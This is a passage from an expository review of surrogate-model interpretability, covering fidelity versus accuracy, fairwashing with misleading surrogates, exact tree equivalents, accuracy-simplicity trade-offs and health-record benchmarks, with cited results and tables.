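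They then simplified the transformer's second attention layer, which determines how much each earlier symbol affects a prediction. One method reduced the layer's vectors to a few dimensions. Another replaced each vector with the nearest of several cluster centres, and a third restricted attention to one earlier symbol. The simplified models are still transformers rather than trees or automata, but researchers likewise study such models as stand-ins for the original.

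With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. On strings with deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases the original handled correctly.

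The third method had the opposite effect. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

Friedman and colleagues think the low-dimensional models kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that matter on unfamiliar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of such a loss. The two strongest components of a network's internal representation were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but at least four were needed to identify a hard one better than chance.

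The problem also appeared in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified and original models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This gap in agreement was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying a single attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) cut agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. But agreement did not differ noticeably for Java code with deeper nesting.

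One remedy is to fit the surrogate to a wider range of inputs, as TREPAN does by generating artificial patients. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, but a feature that matters only for rare inputs may still be too weak for the simplified model to keep. Widening the range also helps only if someone can guess what the new inputs will look like.

### Accuracy that the surrogate misses

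When a surrogate tree and a network make the same yes-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong. Any accuracy advantage the network has therefore comes from the cases where they disagree, and a tree with high fidelity can miss all of it.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows a similar problem for networks that predict numbers. The surrogates are linear models, and R² measures how much of the variation in a target a model reproduces. For fidelity, the target is the network's output, and for accuracy it is the true value. One network predicted people's medical insurance costs:

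| Model | Compared with | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | Network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Linear surrogate | Actual costs | 0.67 |

A linear surrogate could not recover the network's advantage, because it can't fit the data better than the best linear model. The surrogate misses 8% of the network's variation, which is about as much as the network's entire gain over the plain linear model.

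More surprisingly, the surrogate did much worse than the plain linear model. If both linear models fit as well as possible on the same data, a gap of 0.11 means that a weighted sum of the features could predict most of the network's errors. Adding that sum to the network's output would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems unlikely, so the score of 0.67 may partly reflect how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. The result also doesn't hold for all surrogates, since TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained on the original labels.

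Another experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the bottom and top 10%. Errors here are root mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Income range | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
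| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle and top groups, but the network was much more accurate than the surrogate in the middle group and less accurate than the surrogate in the top group. A user could not tell this from the fidelity scores. In the bottom group, fidelity fell sharply, another example of a surrogate failing outside the range it was fitted to.

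None of this is a fault if the surrogate is only meant to describe the network, including its mistakes. Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about a model's behavior, but it is a mistake to treat a faithful surrogate as evidence about what really drives insurance costs or house prices.

### The same outputs from a different mechanism

A surrogate can match a model perfectly while using different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example in which two features are always equal in the data. The model predicts "yes" if the second feature is at least zero, and the surrogate predicts "yes" if the first one is. They agree on every input that occurs, so fidelity is 100%, but someone reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model uses the first feature.

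Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate model led the news organisation ProPublica to an unsupported conclusion about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race to approximate a tool that doesn't take race as an input. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through such correlations.

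Changing one feature while holding the other fixed can check for this. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, a single input with the values 1 and −1 is enough to show the difference. The check requires access to the original model, and the altered inputs may be so unrealistic that its outputs for them mean little.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard than fidelity alone. Tabular foundation models are transformers that receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the other rows without further training. Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that describes how each model turns its internal representation into a prediction. They call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

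1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its predictions agree with the model's on test data with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model named in the rule.

The rule for the model TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives in one late layer. It met the criteria on 40 of 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. It met the criteria on 43 of 49. The best rule for a third model, Mitra, was also a weighted vote, but it failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points too low. The averaging rule also failed on the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers,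 and no other simple rule reproduced that version's predictions.

The line between passing and failing is less clear than these counts make it look. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the vote for TabPFNv2 was 5.0 points less accurate than the model, a larger gap than Mitra's. The rule still passes because Biloš and colleagues count the datasets on which it works. It tends to match the model less well on datasets with many classes.

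When Biloš and colleagues gave every row equal attention weight in the layer that TabPFNv2's rule refers to, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always predicting the most common class. The model therefore needs the attention pattern, but this result doesn't show that the pattern is enough by itself. They acknowledge that later layers may contribute when there are many classes.

They also tried each rule on the other model. The vote was only 47.0% accurate with TabICLv2's internals, compared with 86.4% for the model itself, and the averaging rule was 52.3% accurate with TabPFNv2's, compared with 85.4% for that model. So two models with almost the same accuracy need different descriptions. However, two other simple rules did as well as averaging on TabICLv2, so we can't tell which rule is right by matching outputs.

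Biloš and colleagues judge their rules partly by whether they predict the model's failures. For example, if TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, flipping the labels of the rows with the most attention should be especially damaging, and such targeted changes did reduce accuracy. The researchers don't claim that their rules describe the model's actual internal computation.

### Surrogates chosen to mislead

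If many surrogates match a model about equally well, a dishonest company can publish the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote an algorithm that searches for such surrogates. It generates rule lists with low values of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. A higher β puts more weight on making the surrogate look fair. They used random forests as the original models, one predicting high income from census data and one predicting reoffending:

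| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the original model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of gender or race in the original model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank in the rule list | Last | 13th |

A careful auditor might reject the second rule list because of its low fidelity, but the first one looks acceptable. A few disagreements can hide a bias of this size. Suppose a model's rate of positive predictions is 13 percentage points higher for men than for women, in a group of 500 men and 500 women. A surrogate that changes the prediction from negative to positive for 36 women reduces the difference to 5.8 points, and its fidelity is still 96.4%.

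Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. For every woman in the test whom the income model rejected, the algorithm found a rule list that also rejected her but had an unfairness of zero among people similar to her.

A later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that these surrogates also work for people outside the group they were designed for, and even for other models, which makes them hard to detect. It proposes computing the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, the published surrogate is poor evidence of how fair the original model is.

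Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations fool people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which law students had picked as the most relevant features. They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates:

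| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students were also told beforehand that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

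As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore several surrogates, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six students who could do this trusted the model, which is encouraging, though six is a very small sample. Fairwashing is mainly a danger when the auditor gets only the surrogate, because an auditor who can run the original model can find this kind of unfairness by comparing its predictions for the two groups.

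### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

Rudin has a more general objection, which applies even if everybody is honest. If a surrogate agrees with the original model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. A doctor or judge who doesn't know which ones are wrong can't trust the explanation in any given case, and so can't trust the original model either. If the surrogate always agreed with the original, there would be no reason to keep the original. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

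Wu and colleagues consider their trees' paths trustworthy in a majority of cases, since the trees agree with the networks on about 85–90% of test examples. They call 100% fidelity "undesirable" in some sense, because they want the network to do better than the tree on difficult examples.

Their best answer to Rudin is a suggestion from Wu and colleagues' work on regional trees: run both models on each new input and take more care when they disagree. This meets part of the objection, because the doctor can see from the comparison whether this patient is one of the 10% on whom the predictions differ.

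Flagging the cases where the tree disagrees with the network doesn't explain why the network made those predictions. Any accuracy advantage the network has over the tree comes from these cases, so a hospital that keeps the network because it is more accurate would have no explanation for the predictions that make it more accurate.

The flag also doesn't show which model is right. Of the six new patients on whom the hospital's network and tree disagreed, the network was right about four and the tree about two. A doctor would probably do better to follow the network, but would then have to act without an explanation.

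An explanation can also be wrong when no flag appears. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, the models never disagree on real data, so no flag would appear, even though the surrogate attributes every prediction to the wrong feature. Comparing yes-no labels also hides differences in confidence. If a network gives a patient a risk of 0.51 and a tree gives the same patient 0.95, both predict "high risk". Comparing the probabilities would catch this, but somebody has to decide how large a difference should trigger a warning.

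### Guaranteed equality

Some methods avoid these problems by building a surrogate that gives the same output as the original model on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) does this for random forests by finding the smallest equivalent decision tree.

A single tree that matches a forest exactly is easy to construct if its size doesn't matter. You can attach a copy of the forest's second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then passes through all the trees, and its final leaf can store the result of their vote. With ten trees that are each three questions deep, a path can have 30 questions, and the combined tree can have 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion.

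Finding the smallest equivalent tree is the hard part. The forest's thresholds divide the inputs into boxes, and the forest makes the same prediction throughout each of the smallest boxes. Dynamic programming finds the best tree for a large box by trying every possible split and combining the best trees already found for the two parts. With five features and nine thresholds per feature, there are about 500 million boxes of different sizes and positions to consider.

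*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard and that its depth can be as large as the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees. In the worst case, the smallest tree is as deep as the one from the simple construction. NP-hard problems can sometimes be solved in practice. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common class of these problems a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but this speedup doesn't reduce the size of the smallest exact tree.

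*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* found that many parts of the exact trees only reproduced the forest's behavior in regions that didn't help to classify samples. On six datasets, pruning made the trees much simpler without making their predictions worse. However, a pruned tree may no longer match the forest everywhere, so its fidelity has to be measured again.

If the surrogate matches the original on every input, most of the problems above disappear. The surrogate is exactly as accurate as the original and can't diverge from it on new data. It also can't replace a feature with a correlated one, because the two models would then differ on some input that breaks the correlation, even if the data contains no such input. A company therefore couldn't use an exact surrogate to hide its model's reliance on race. The surrogate might still reach its predictions through different internal steps, but no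 change to the inputs could reveal the difference.

This guarantee is rarely practical for neural networks, because the exact tree for even a small ReLU network can be far too large to read.

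## The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

A model simple enough to read may be less accurate than a complex one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Requiring interpretability then means accepting lower accuracy.

Researchers usually estimate how much accuracy is lost for simplicity by plotting a curve. For tree regularisation, they train networks at many values of the regularisation strength λ, fit a tree to each network, and plot the network's AUC against the tree's average path length (APL). For standalone trees, they vary the minimum leaf size. One method beats another at an APL of 5, for example, if its curve is higher there. Comparing just two models can't establish this, because the more accurate one may also be more complex.

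### How the curves can mislead

A plot of accuracy against simplicity compares a method only with the baselines it includes. The sepsis plots, for example, omit the five-unit network that did well without any tree penalty.

Complexity scores can also differ in how they combine path lengths across trees. A network with four outputs and three patient groups needs 12 trees. Wu and colleagues define the network's complexity by adding path lengths over outputs and averaging them over groups. If every tree has an APL of 5, the complexity is 20 by this rule, 60 if path lengths are added over both outputs and groups, and 5 if they are averaged over both.

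Another problem is picking the best of many runs. In the regional experiments, Wu and colleagues trained three networks at each of 20 strengths and plotted their scores on test data. Readers tend to focus on the highest scores in such a plot, which include the luckiest runs. Suppose ten networks have the same path length and a true AUC of 0.80, and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average, while a baseline with the same true AUC, trained once, will average 0.80. That difference is as large as some of the gains reported for HIV. Choosing the strength λ on validation data and then testing only the chosen network avoids the problem.

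### Three models

Even a carefully drawn curve can mix up three models: the regularised network, the tree extracted from it, and a standalone tree trained on the true labels. Each pair answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Regularised network and standalone tree | Is it worth keeping a network in use? |
| Extracted tree and standalone tree | Did the network help to find a better tree? |
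| Regularised network and extracted tree | How much accuracy is lost by using the tree instead of the network? |

Plots for tree regularisation usually show the network's AUC against the tree's path length, although the tree may be much less accurate than the network. In one power-grid result, the gap was almost 13 percentage points.

### The case for using a network

The best argument for a network is that it may be more accurate than any small tree. A hospital can then use the network for its predictions and a small tree as an approximate guide to them.

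Second, a network may help find a better tree even if nobody uses the network afterwards. It can smooth noise in the labels and label as many new inputs as the tree-growing algorithm needs. Extracted trees were more accurate than standalone ones in Craven and Shavlik's experiments and in the polynomial experiment.

### The case for training a simple model directly

Rudin argues that a trade-off is uncommon for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure. Once researchers have prepared such data well, simple and complex methods often perform about equally. Many models can then be nearly as accurate as the best one, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. According to Vidal and Ferry, the question is then which of the accurate models to choose.

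Semenova, Rudin and colleagues give a reason to expect a simple model among those that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose a hospital predicts risk from a single age threshold, and every threshold from 61 to 67 is within one percentage point of the best accuracy. Any range that wide contains a multiple of five, in this case 65. A narrower range, such as 61.2 to 61.9, might contain no round number. Similarly, if simple models are spread throughout the space of possible models, a large enough set of accurate models has to contain a simple one. However, this argument doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and the set may be small for a given problem.

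Wu and colleagues start from a similar premise, that deep networks have many solutions of similar accuracy. This invites the objection that a small tree with high fidelity to an accurate network must be nearly as accurate, so the tree could replace the network. The best reply is that training through the network may have been the easiest way to find the tree, or that the remaining difference in accuracy matters in a hospital.

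### When simplicity costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both positions can be right. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that somebody can divide a class of models H into readable and unreadable ones, and they call the readable subset H_I. A learning algorithm picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data, either from all of H or only from H_I. The error rate of the chosen model on new data has two parts:

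error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. Restricting the choice to H_I cannot lower it. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. It's often lower for a smaller class, because fewer models can fit the training data by luck. The standard bound on it is proportional to √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the class, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit.

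Here are some made-up numbers for the hospital:

| Training patients | Small trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% + 3% = 17% | 10% + 9% = 19% |
| 50,000 | 14% + 0.3% = 14.3% | 10% + 0.9% = 10.9% |

With 500 patients, the restriction to small trees improves accuracy. With 100 times as many, the estimation errors are ten times smaller and the networks are more accurate. If the best small tree also had an error rate of 10%, the restriction would not reduce accuracy at either size.

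A more complex class can sometimes have lower estimation error than a simpler one. If the best model in a class makes almost no mistakes, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m rather than √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01, ignoring constants. A simpler class with a capacity of 25 that can't fit the data well stays at the slower rate, which gives 0.05. The simpler class then has higher approximation error and higher estimation error.

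H_I can also be the set of networks that a simple surrogate copies well, which is close to what tree regularisation looks for. The theory doesn't quite apply in that case, because it requires the criterion for readability to be independent of the training data, and Wu and colleagues compute path lengths on the training inputs. Dziugaite and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

### A readable rule that is hard to find

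Insisting on a readable model can also cost computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from a textbook, in which the true rule is an "or" of three "and" conditions. A hospital version might be:

(over 80 and fast breathing) or (low blood pressure and fever) or (confused and cold)

Suppose there are 20 yes-no features and some rule of this form classifies every patient correctly. No algorithm can find a rule of this form from the data in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

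The same rule can also be written as an "and" of many "or" conditions. Taking one condition from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triples, such as "over 80 or low blood pressure or confused", and a patient is high-risk if all eight are true. A rule of this kind is easy to learn:

1. List every possible triple. With 20 features and their opposites there are 40 conditions, so there are 40³ = 64,000 triples.
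2. Go through the high-risk patients and delete every triple that is false for any of them.
3. Predict high risk for new patients who satisfy all the remaining triples.

This is fast, but thousands of triples may remain, so the learned rule may be unreadable. It also needs more data, because the bound on the number of examples grows with the cube of the number of features rather than linearly. The approximation error is zero either way.

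The example gives only limited support to extraction. If a fast method could always compress the long rule into an accurate rule with three brackets, it would also solve the original problem quickly. Extraction must therefore be slow in the worst case too.

### Exact search and greedy trees

Anyone who wants to train a simple tree directly can use CART, which is greedy, or an algorithm that searches for the best possible tree. Algorithms for optimal sparse trees, such as that of Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), minimise the share of training examples misclassified plus a penalty for every leaf. With 200 patients and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf has to correct more than two mistakes to lower the total.

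Exact search isn't always better on new data. Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, compared tree-training methods on 64 classification datasets, limiting every tree to a depth of five. DL8.5 finds the tree with the fewest training mistakes. GradTree trains a tree by gradient descent. Two of the methods extract a tree from TabPFN, one of the tabular foundation models that Biloš and colleagues studied. MotherTree is a transformer that Wang and Johansson trained on artificial datasets to read a table of labelled examples and output a finished tree. These are average AUCs with at most 200 training examples per dataset:

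| Method | TabArena, two classes | TabArena, more classes | OpenML-CC18, two classes | OpenML-CC18, more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.670 | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| CART, extracted from TabPFN | 0.659 | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| DL8.5 | 0.604 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| GradTree | 0.635 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| GradTree, extracted from TabPFN | 0.655 | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| MotherTree | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
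| MotherTree, then tuned | 0.680 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

DL8.5 did worse than CART in every column, and CART stayed ahead with larger training sets. Overfitting is a likely reason. A tree of depth five can have 32 leaves, which is about six examples per leaf with 200 examples, and a thorough search easily finds splits that fit so few by chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DL8.5, which is trained to minimise mistakes rather than to rank cases well, as AUC requires. The studies that Vidal and Ferry cite found gains of a few percentage points from exact search, so the result depends on the data and on how the search limits complexity.

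As in the XOR task, greedy methods struggle when features matter only in combination. Wang and Johansson tested a harder version, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of relevant yes-no features are on. They also added distractors, which are noisy copies of the label. With five relevant features and a depth limit of five, a perfect tree has to test all five on every path. But CART starts with a distractor, because a distractor is informative by itself and no relevant feature is. That leaves four levels for the relevant features, and any four of those features give no information about the label. Most methods got much worse once there were more distractors than the depth limit could accommodate, while the tuned MotherTree got worse more gradually.

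### Trees from foundation models

The same experiments test whether a network helps find a better tree. With 200 examples, extraction from TabPFN helped GradTree in three of the four columns but slightly hurt CART in three. With 1,000 examples, CART extracted from TabPFN had the best average rank of all the methods. One might have expected extraction to help more with 200 examples, since models like TabPFN are known for doing well with little data.

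With only 100 examples, MotherTree and its tuned version did best. MotherTree learns from true labels rather than from a target network, so its trees aren't surrogates. The result still supports the idea that a network can guide the search for a simple model. But without tuning, MotherTree did worse than CART on datasets with more than two classes. It also always produces a full tree of depth five, even when a smaller one would be enough. Wang and Johansson acknowledge that combining many trees gives better predictions than any single tree.

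Language models can also bring subject knowledge to the building of trees. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model tools to build, analyse and change a decision tree. On small datasets, the resulting trees beat CART and several newer methods and were competitive with tree ensembles. A person can also check the model's written reasoning for biases or leaked answers. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) uses the language model only to propose single rules, and uses statistics to arrange them into a tree. It warns that the rules may be useless if the model has little knowledge of the subject, and that they can carry over the model's biases.

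Other work distils foundation models into models that are larger than a single tree. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils them into gradient-boosted trees, which take less compute to run. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses distillation only to choose which features interact in an otherwise simple model.

### Health records

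Health records are an important test of Rudin's position because they are structured data and the decisions are serious. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) reported that deep models consistently did better than several existing methods. Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, were less impressed. They looked for studies that had used exactly the same data, tasks and scoring, and found 19 that followed one benchmark based on the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. They averaged the scores for each kind of model:

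| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | Attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Length of stay (kappa) | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.415 |
| Type of illness (AUC) | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| Death within 24 hours (AUC) | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.895 |

The deep models were slightly better at the last two tasks. For death in hospital and length of stay, Bellamy and colleagues found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. Given their standard errors, the LSTM's advantage for death in hospital could plausibly be from −0.01 to 0.045. Bellamy and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the best scores over about three years.

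Newer comparisons are less favorable to logistic regression. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 12 models and tested them on two hospital datasets. Half the tasks came from experts, and the other half involved predicting whether a randomly chosen event would occur within a random period. Gradient-boosted trees ranked first in all four combinations of dataset and task type, ahead of every neural network. Logistic regression was always in the bottom three, along with two neural networks. Using a more complex model than logistic regression therefore improved performance, but that model didn't need to be a deep network. Pollet and McDermott caution that their versions of the models may contain errors because they didn't consult the original developers.

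The cost of simplicity also varies greatly between outcomes. *FoMoH* (2025) gives AUCs for both kinds of model on MIMIC-IV, a later version of the same database. These pairs come from one software package:

| Outcome | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.021 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.024 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.039 |
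| Readmission | 0.685 | 0.750 | 0.065 |
| Stroke | 0.521 | 0.688 | 0.167 |
| Heart attack | 0.572 | 0.795 | 0.223 |

The last two differences may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model. Logistic regression did little better than guessing at predicting strokes and heart attacks, although age alone would probably do better. The poor results may come from how the researchers fitted the model rather than from its simplicity. For fatty liver disease, a logistic regression from another package scored 0.650, higher than both boosted models.

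Logistic regression isn't necessarily readable either. The version that Pollet and McDermott tested uses the same thousands of features as the boosted trees, and adding up that many weighted features by hand is no easier than following a large tree. A fair test of Rudin's position would compare a complex model with one that a doctor can follow, such as a short tree or a score based on ten features.

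Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two earlier studies. In one, random forests beat the main readable method across 16 biopharmaceutical tasks by an average of less than five percentage points of accuracy and less than 0.1 of AUC, though an AUC difference close to 0.1 would be substantial. The other examined real policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

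### Complexity scores and human readers

All of these comparisons assume that a lower complexity score means a model is easier to understand. Controlled experiments support this only in part.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues had about 50 students answer questions about models in different formats. Larger models led to slower and less accurate answers, as a complexity score would predict. But the students were also faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. A table and a tree can contain the same logic, so a count of decisions can't capture this difference.

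Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the complexity of rule sets and asked people recruited online to predict a model's output, check a given output, or say whether a change to the input would change the output. More complex rules took longer to use. The clearest effect came from new concepts, meaning intermediate terms that the reader had to work out before applying a rule. Repeating the same term in several rules mattered less. Average path length doesn't reflect the extra work of a new concept, because it counts every question as one step.

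Being able to follow a model also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its calculation or only its output. People who saw the calculation with two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to process.
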